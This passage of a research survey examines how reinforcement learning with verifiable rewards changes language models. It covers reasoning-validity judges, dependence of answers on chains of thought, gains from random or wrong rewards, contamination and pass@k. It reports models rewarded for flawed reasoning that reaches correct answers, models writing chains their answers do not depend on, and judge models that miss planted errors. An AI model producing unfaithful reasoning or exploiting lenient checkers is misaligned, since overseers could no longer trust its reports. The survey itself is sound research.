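Their explanation for the improvement rests on one assumption, that sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to end in the correct answer. Let $p$ be the chance that the model writes a sound chain, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound chain leads to the correct answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for a flawed chain. In a large group, the average advantages are

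$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, sound chains have a positive average advantage and flawed ones a negative one, so training makes sound chains more common. Suppose a fifth of the chains are sound, and that sound chains succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The average advantage is then about +1.46 for a sound chain and −0.36 for a flawed one.

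These are averages, however, and a flawed chain that reaches the correct answer gets the same advantage as a sound chain that does, about +1.69 in this example. Because the average reward is 0.26, training will strengthen any flawed habit that succeeds more than 26% of the time, at least at first, even while flawed reasoning as a whole declines. The assumption can also fail, since $\beta$ may exceed $\alpha$ if a sound derivation usually hits the token limit and a guess does not. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could reinforce a base model's false beliefs if they happen to produce correct answers. They also note that the theorem covers only the training problems and does not guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

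Accuracy can rise with little increase in sound reasoning. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), accuracy on a set of hard problems rose from 11.36% to 13.79% between steps 40 and 100 of training. When only answers with approved reasoning were counted, accuracy rose from 9.01% to 9.57%, less than a quarter as much. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school arithmetic and rewarded only for its answers still made errors in derivation and arithmetic. Rewarding only the steps led to contradictions instead, and combining the two rewards produced the fewest serious errors.

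### Judges that miss planted errors

All of these judged scores depend on whether the judge can recognise bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by planting errors in 720 correct solutions from two newer Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They used Wen and colleagues' original judge and two larger ones, with almost the same instructions and the majority rule. These are the percentages of solutions that each judge approved:

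| Version of the solution | Original judge (8B) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number changed mid-solution, correct answer kept | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Only the final answer changed | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Answer changed to the same wrong value throughout | 62 | 54 | 25 |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning, but not the answer, lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges often rejected a wrong final answer, but were more lenient when the wrong value also appeared throughout the reasoning. They seem to have checked mainly whether the answer matched the reasoning. That check is of little help in CoT-Pass@k, which uses the judge only on solutions with correct answers.

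A single altered number may look like a typo, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps relied on it. The judges may still catch cruder mistakes, such as taking a rhombus for a square. The Qwen3.6 judge approved 61.6% of the correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from newer small models. Requiring the judge's approval lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones, so CoT-Pass@k adds little to pass@k for newer models.

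Asking the same judge three times helps only with random errors. If the judge misses a gap in a proof every time, the proof will pass even the strictest rule. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution left out a rule it needed. A formal checker rejected the step, but judge models accepted it, apparently filling in the missing rule. Different judges can make the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) adds that a model unable to tell whether an answer is correct may also be unable to assess the reasoning behind it. This is a concern when an 8-billion-parameter model judges competition mathematics.

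These errors could favour the trained model. Wen and colleagues observed that the base model's mistakes were more obvious, while the trained model's were subtler and the judges agreed less about them. A judge that misses subtle mistakes would approve too many of the trained model's solutions. Making 1,024 attempts worsens the problem, because one wrongly approved solution is enough for a question to count as solved. On one 2025 question, the trained model had 454 correct answers and four approved solutions. A false-approval rate of 1% would be enough to explain those four approvals.

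A stricter threshold reduces that risk. If a question counts only when the judge approves at least six solutions, the trained model leads by 20 questions to 11 on AIME 2024 and by 16 to 8 on AIME 2025. Scattered false approvals therefore probably do not explain the whole gap, but it could still be explained by a judge that consistently misses the kind of mistake the trained model makes.

Evidence from judging the written reasoning is weaker for small models. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and had GPT-4o label the errors in its solutions. On problems that both the starting model and the trained model answered correctly, up to 96% of the trained model's solutions had no labelled errors, a higher share than for the starting model. But GPT-4o's labels were only 57.8% accurate when checked against human labels, and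 unboxed answers counted as errors, so some of the improvement may be in formatting. Samineni and colleagues also caution that steps without local errors need not add up to a valid solution.

### Does the model use what it writes?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, left validity aside and asked whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought and whether a reader could follow the chain to the answer. To measure dependence, they cut the chain off after each token and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to its eventual answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between these probabilities and the one after the full chain:

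$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. A CIR near zero means that the model's confidence in its answer was about the same at the start of the chain as at the end. The score can also be low if the model reaches the answer in its first few steps and spends the rest of the chain checking it, so a low CIR does not prove that no step contributed to the answer.

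The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain alone is enough to determine the answer. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the chain and asked GPT-4o-mini to derive it from what remained, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they differ. Neither measure requires the reasoning to be correct.

The experiments used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, including small sudokus, geometry and rearranging the numbers in a grid. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On futoshiki, a number-placing puzzle, the trained Llama model's entire reasoning chain was "reasoning process here", copied from the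 prompt.

As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, this model scored about 5 points higher on average than the one trained to reason. Where either measure was high, the model trained to reason led by 18 points. This is the paper's strongest evidence that, on some tasks, the model learned to give better answers without needing the text it wrote first, because the result does not depend on how either measure is defined.

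A little supervised training beforehand changed this. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, and fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, leaving out the final answers. After reinforcement learning alone, CIR was about 0.05, SR was below 0.1 and accuracy was about 30%. With two or eight worked examples per task before reinforcement learning, CIR reached about 0.18 to 0.28 and SR 0.45 to 0.5. With 512, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.75. Accuracy rose to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The starting model may rarely have written useful reasoning on these tasks, which would have left reinforcement learning with little to strengthen. However, the extra accuracy may come from methods the model copied from o3-mini.

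Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures without using worked examples, and accuracy stayed about the same. But a model can depend on reasoning that makes no sense. For a puzzle about swapping binary digits, a model trained with the CIR reward wrote a chain that listed dozens of unrelated numbers and then gave the answer as 557.

### Why both results can hold

Wen and colleagues measured whether the steps behind correct answers were valid, mostly in a large model on competition mathematics. Yu and colleagues measured whether small models' answers depended on their written reasoning, mostly on puzzles. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, Yu and colleagues found that CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. The two papers' results on mathematics are therefore consistent.

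Even there, the measures can give conflicting results for a single solution. Yu and colleagues illustrate the clearer, more detailed reasoning after training with a solution to a problem about the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model described it as a triangle that has the wrong corners but the same area. A reader could follow the text to the correct answer, but a competent judge should reject the reasoning as invalid.

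Wen and colleagues' formula also suggests why reasoning decayed on some of the puzzles. If a model can answer equally well whatever it writes first, $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and both average advantages are zero. Rewarding correct answers then does not train the model to write sound steps, or any steps at all.

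## Why do some models improve when the reward is random or wrong?

To find out what rewarding correct answers contributes, experimenters can train a model with the same questions, algorithm and number of steps, but reward answers at random. If the score still rises, the improvement cannot come from the model learning which answers were correct.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove this formally. Let $R$ be the reward, $C$ whether the answer is correct, $X$ the question and $H$ everything that happened earlier in training. When a coin toss sets the reward, the information that $R$ carries about $C$ is zero:

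$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

Replacing the answer key would not change the training, so any gain must come from the questions, the algorithm, or what the model could already do.

Subtracting one gain from the other can still mislead. If true rewards add 29 points and random ones add 21, the 8-point difference does not necessarily measure how much mathematics the model learned from correct answers, because the two runs may have improved in different ways.

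### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps under each of five rewards, starting from a measured 49.4% on MATH-500. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Reward | What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | the starting model's most common answer in 64 tries | +27.1 |
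| Wrong | one particular incorrect answer | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | any box with something in it | +13.8 |

All five gains are probably overstated because, as Chandak and colleagues pointed out, the starting score was low for this model. The order of the last two depends on when training stops. At step 150, the format-trained model scored 71.4% and the randomly rewarded one scored 65.0%.

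Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo-2-7B improved clearly only with true rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. A method tested only on Qwen models could therefore look successful whatever its reward measured.

Unlike the coin toss, the wrong-answer reward carries information. Shao and colleagues took training problems on which the model's most common answer was incorrect and rewarded that answer. They suggest that many such answers come from mostly sound work. They also suggest that the reward is partly for format, because an answer earns it only if a program can read the answer.

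Some of the labels assumed to be wrong may be right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that when one group built labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, 16.4% of them were correct. Either the answer key was incomplete or the checking program had missed an equivalent form.

Wrong labels are still worse than correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained entirely on its own wrong answers earned 149% more reward than one trained on clean data, because it already favoured those answers. Training reinforced its mistakes, and according to Gupta and Joshi, it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on clean data. This is consistent with the table, where the model trained on the wrong reward outperforms the starting model but not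 the one trained on the true reward.

### Python that never runs

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that could explain the gains and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code when answering math problems. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python, although the model could not run code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, wrote the program's output itself, correct to more than a dozen decimal places, and then gave the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

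The model's answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training with the wrong or format reward raised the share of answers with code to about 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards raised it more slowly, to 95.6%. True rewards also raised it at first, but it fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

More code cannot be the whole explanation. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracy, a rise from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted the overall score to about 59%, which is roughly half of the gain from random rewards. (The model may also have used code on the easier problems to begin with, in which case the switch would explain less.)

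Experiments that directly changed the habit give mixed support. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained Qwen model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. But Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the untrained Qwen model at 64.3% with an ordinary prompt, so the sentence may only have made up for a poor prompt.

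In another experiment, answers earned a reward only if they contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping, as expected. The wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on harder tests, so it must also have strengthened something besides Python use, perhaps a tendency to stop repeating text.

The same explanation applies in reverse to Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, it used code in 92.2% of its answers, but its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% without. Nearly all of its average gain came from problems on which training led it to stop using code.

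### How clipping could favour old habits

It is still unclear why rewards assigned by coin toss would strengthen any habit. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, and a coin toss penalises a correct answer as often as it rewards one, so the updates to the model should cancel out on average.

Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining push to clipping, the limit on how far one step can change an answer's probability. Their training program collected a batch of answers, split it into eight portions and updated the model after each portion. By the later portions, the model was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. Let $r$ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For a token in an answer with advantage $A$, GRPO maximises

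$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any $r$ outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. Once a token has become more than 20% likelier, a reward no longer raises its probability, but a penalty still lowers it. Once it has become more than 20% less likely, a penalty has no further effect, but a reward still raises it. With coin-toss rewards, the average push on the token is therefore

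$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } r < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le r \le 1.2 \\ -\mu & \text{if } r > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

for some positive $\mu$. This pulls every token back towards where it was, but it restrains rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach its upper limit at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never holds it down. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Common choices can therefore drift upwards while rare ones stay rare, and the model does more of what it usually does. That helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose usual method is its better one. It would not help a fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B that wrote code in 98% of its answers and was right only 21% of the time when it did.

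When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the average token probability stayed level and the model did not reliably improve. But when they only switched clipping off in the code, results varied greatly from run to run, and some runs still reached high accuracy. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but in the 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

### Memorised test questions

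Clipping would also strengthen memorised answers, since a model gives high probability to text it has memorised. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models the first part of a problem and asking them to continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and went on to the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question. This table shows how often each model completed a problem word for word from its first 60%, in percentages:

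| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, so the contrast is very strong evidence that these models had read many of the older questions. It is weaker evidence that they had memorised the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, but it could have restored the questions and then solved them normally. Shao and colleagues also observed that this model stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which it could not do by recalling stored answers.

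Random and wrong rewards produce smaller gains on benchmarks with less contamination. On AIME 2024, each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On AIME 2025, rewards other than the true one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions from random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, with expressions of either five or ten steps. Because the answers have long decimals that a model almost never matches exactly, they gave partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, the reward was

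$$1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is again a tiny constant. If the true answer is 100, an answer of 99.5 earns about 0.75.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average reward surpassed the starting model's best result in 16 tries. Training with random rewards was unstable and did not reliably improve the model. Rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined its performance.

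Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help on every task, but it does not isolate contamination. Besides being new, long sums differ from competition problems in leaving little choice of method, so a model may have no better habit for random rewards to bring out. Their own analysis of clipping supports a similar point, since a typical token on ten-step problems has a probability of about 0.5, and at that level clipping does little to raise or lower it.

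Evidence from inside the models doesn't settle the question either. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes the gains came from memory.

### A challenge to both accounts

Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) reject clipping as the cause of the improvement and doubt that contamination is necessary for it. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping. The model often improved without clipping and got worse in some runs with it, contrary to Shao and colleagues' account. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point.

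They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the repeated runs, because the unclipped part averages zero when rewards are random, and the smaller correction could eventually outweigh it if it kept pushing in the same direction.

Clipping's one consistent effect was to lower entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Without clipping, entropy rose. Accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell, so greater confidence does not explain the gains.

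Chen and colleagues argue that what matters is how strong the model is on the training problems. Suppose $n$ of a group's $G$ answers are correct. They measure how much of the push towards correct answers a random reward destroys, and find that on average it is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the formula gives a loss of 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. But this loss equals all of the push that true rewards would have given, so on average no push remains for either strong or weak models. The formula also gives 1.75 when only two answers are correct. Chen and colleagues distinguish this case from the one with 14 correct answers by showing that a strong model's losses come less from rewarded mistakes and more from unrewarded correct answers. That could explain why random rewards harm a strong model less, but not why they would improve it.

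Chen and colleagues' experiments fit the claim better than their theory does. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 improved with random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not, although Shao and colleagues had found a slow gain for that Qwen model. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving. But they describe both the Llama model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, so the Llama model's gain on that test may reflect memorization. Distilled models also write long answers, so some of the gain may have come from more answers finishing within the 8,192-token limit.

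### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues provide better evidence against the idea that contamination alone explains the improvement, because they tested on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers trained it first on general text and then on a more selective mixture rich in task-focused material.

In one experiment, they took a checkpoint from the end of the general stage and another from just after the second stage began. Both learned from exactly the same stored answers with the same coin-toss rewards, in 16 runs each. These are the results, in percentages and percentage points:

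| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same text, even when the weaker model had written it. The same number of correct answers happened to earn a reward for both learners, so that number cannot explain the difference, and something about the learner itself must matter.

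In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after four hash signs. A checkpoint from later in the second stage scored 20.5% on real problems before this training, and the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

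A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens and coin tosses, so the successful run must have brought out something the model already had. That may be an ability to work through problems, or mostly the answer format, which is given in the instruction. Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be superficial. The 68.5% figure also calls for caution, because picking the best of 32 runs requires the answer key, even though training didn't use it.

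They propose using the average gain as a measurement of the starting model. If $J$ is accuracy, $\theta_0$ the checkpoint and $\theta_{\text{rand}}$ the model after training on random rewards, then

$$\Delta_{\text{rand}} = \mathbb{E}\,[J(\theta_{\text{rand}})] - J(\theta_0)$$

Mao and colleagues distinguish three phases by comparing the gains from random and true rewards. In the dormant phase, early in the general stage, neither reward added more than half a point on average. In the receptive phase, at the end of that stage, true rewards added 79.5 points and random ones 4.3. In the "autodidactic" phase, just into the second stage, random rewards added 26.8 points.

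The last stage is unstable. Half of the eight runs produced nearly all of the 26.8-point gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the second stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. A single random-reward run could therefore be misleading about a model.

### Training on one problem

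True rewards can also carry very little information. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% it reached when trained on 1,209 problems instead. The untrained model could already do nearly all of the problem, whose last step is calculating the cube root of 2,048. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7, the more accurate value, 57.8% of the time and 12.8, the dataset's answer, 6.3% of the time.

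The model mastered the sail problem within 100 training steps, but its test score kept rising for well over a thousand more. By step 1,860, its working on the sail problem was multilingual gibberish mixed with the right calculation, yet it still wrote normal solutions to test problems and scored 74% on them. The model improved in algebra, geometry and number theory, which one problem cannot have taught it.

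Changing the rewarded answer shows how little of the gain depended on it. Wang and colleagues also gave the model a small bonus for spreading its probability over more tokens, and in one run they kept only that bonus. These are the best MATH-500 scores from each run, in percentages:

| Rewarded answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the answer in the dataset | 74.8 |
| 12.7, the more exact answer | 73.4 |
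| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0 |
| 929725, a wrong answer it practically never gives | 64.4 |
| None, with the bonus for variety alone | 63.4 |

The model gained about 27 points from the bonus alone, with no reward for any answer, compared with roughly 39 when the dataset's answer was rewarded. Before training, it had responded to one test problem by copying it out and then writing "Highlight" repeatedly, so part of the gain must come from producing an answer at all. Correctness still mattered for the rest. Rewarding the answer 12.8 or 12.7 added about 10 points to the gain from the bonus, while rewarding the answer 4 reduced it by 6 points.

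As with random rewards, the size of the effect depends on the model. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training on the full set raised it only to 43.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, which is hard to explain except as elicitation.

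### What to report beside the control

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. They recommend that researchers report random-reward and format-reward baselines and test more than one model family. They also ask for questions written after the model's training-data cutoff, a test for contamination, pass@k alongside ordinary accuracy, and results from several runs.

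Repeated runs are especially important for the random-reward control because training is more erratic with random rewards than with true ones. The control also needs as many steps as the real training and a prompt that suits the untrained model.

A large gain from true rewards and none from random ones, as in OLMo-2 at the end of its general training, shows that the gain depended on information about which answers were correct, but not that the model acquired new reasoning. GRPO can use that information to pick out a method the model already produces once in a hundred tries, which it can't do with random rewards.

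## Could the starting model already solve the same problems if given many tries?

One way to test whether a trained model's solutions were already possible for the starting model is to ask the starting model the same questions hundreds of times. Researchers summarise the result with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If training gave a model new methods, it should solve some problems that the starting model still fails after many tries. An influential 2025 study found instead that starting models matched their trained versions, and often beat them, once $k$ was large enough.

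### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, then pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. To estimate it, an experimenter samples $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and applies the formula that CoT-Pass@k adapts:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers, drawn from the $n$, that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 56 of these contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. This estimator is right on average. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula instead gives 67%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

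When the number of sampled answers $n$ equals $k$, the pass@k estimate for a single problem can only be 0 or 1, so one lucky correct answer is enough to make it 1. *QuestA* (2025) reduces this noise by sampling at least $2k$ answers. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues warn in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often gives unstable model rankings when there are few samples.

### Why the curves can cross

Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Training raises accuracy on a single try (pass@1) from 16% to 45%. But with 256 tries per problem, the starting model almost always solves both, so its pass@256 is about 99.7%, compared with 50% for the trained model. The starting model is already ahead at seven tries.

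*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that such trade-offs can be unavoidable in a simplified model of training, where many problems share the same few strategies. If one strategy solves problem A and another solves problem B, moving probability from the second strategy to the first must make the model less likely to solve B. The curves must cross when these losses reach the hardest problems.

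### The starting models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for crossings in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with their SimpleRL-Zoo versions on six tests. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For programming, they used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions and a 14-billion-parameter distilled model. For the picture problems, they used a 7-billion-parameter vision model trained on geometry.

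Both models in a mathematics pair were given the prompt used in the trained model's reinforcement learning, with no worked examples. They could write up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6. The template experiments showed that an unfamiliar prompt can badly hurt a base model's performance. This handicap makes the gains from training look too large at one try, but it strengthens any finding that the base model wins at large $k$.

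The trained models scored higher with few tries in all three domains, but the starting models caught up, usually within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed it over 450 steps. These are the results with GRPO, in percentages:

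| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | 821 similar new problems, pass@1 | 821 similar new problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The final drop is about 43 of the 821 new problems, which is too many for sampling noise to explain, though it comes from a single training run. On MATH-500, however, the models trained with GRPO and five other algorithms all scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model at 256 tries. The paper's statement that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large $k$ is therefore too strong.

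A trained model's average could fall even if it solved some new problems, so Yue and colleagues listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 questions at least once. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

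They go further and conclude that every reasoning path the trained models use already exists in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most predictable answers. But the test covered only two AIME problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide how rare a solution is. In the earlier example of a 500-token answer with ten crucial tokens at 20% each, the base model produces the solution about once in 10 million tries. If all the other tokens are certain, those ten raise the perplexity only from 1.00 to 1.03.

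The comparison with distillation is more persuasive. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model at every $k$ that Yue and colleagues tested. Pass@k can therefore detect when a model solves a wider range of problems than its base model, but it showed no such gain for the reinforcement-trained version of the same base model.

### Which problems gain

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sorted problems by how often the starting model solved them. They sampled 256 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its Oat-Zero version, and from Qwen2.5-3B before and after their own training run. The 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, while its pass@256 fell from 97.2% to 97.0%, a difference of one question. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 63.6%, and its pass@256 stayed at 95.8%.

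Nearly all of the gain came from problems that the starting model already solved fairly often. Success rates rose by 36.6 percentage points on training questions that the starting model had answered correctly in 65 to 128 of 256 tries, and by 24.7 points on those it had answered correctly in 17 to 64 tries. They rose by 0.6 points on questions it had answered correctly one to four times, and by 0.5 points on questions it had never answered correctly.

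GRPO's use of groups explains much of this. If a model solves a problem 96 times in 256, a group of eight answers has a 98% chance of containing a correct one. If it solves the problem only three times in 256, the chance falls to 9%, and the model learns nothing about the problem from groups in which every answer is wrong. Most updates therefore come from easier problems, and because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, those updates can make the rare correct answers even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise traces losses to problems whose correct answers are too rare to appear reliably in a group. Keeping the model close to its starting behaviour on those problems preserved the rare solutions.

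Kim and colleagues conclude that easy problems gain at the expense of hard ones, but their counts give little support to the claim that hard problems lose. Of the 18 MATH-500 questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved one to four times, three fell to zero after training. A problem that a model solves on average once in 256 tries will go unsolved in a fresh set of 256 about 37% of the time. If the 18 questions were spread evenly over counts of one to four, two or three would fall to zero by chance, even without training.

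The same paper also has some evidence that reinforcement learning may add something new. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. When they fine-tuned it on the trained model's correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 11.6 points, almost as much as with reinforcement learning. They infer that training produced responses of a quality the base model's output lacked. The experiment can't establish this, because such responses might have been merely rare among the 256 samples. Still, a trained model can solve the same problems in better ways, and pass@k would not detect the difference.

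Kim and colleagues also asked why distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve. Their own distilled model learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but only on questions that the base model had already solved at least once. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, but when both models were given many tries, it did no better than the base model and sometimes did worse. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 of R1's responses, reached 70.0% on AIME 2025 with 256 tries. The base model reached 56.7%, and scored no higher with 512. Kim and colleagues attribute the wider range to new knowledge rather than new reasoning patterns. However, DeepSeek's model was also trained on far more text than theirs, and the gap on AIME is four questions.

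### Lucky answers

The risk of counting lucky guesses as successes grows with the number of tries, $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so with 1,024 tries per question, random guessing would find the correct answer at least once on about 64% of questions, or about 19 of the 30.

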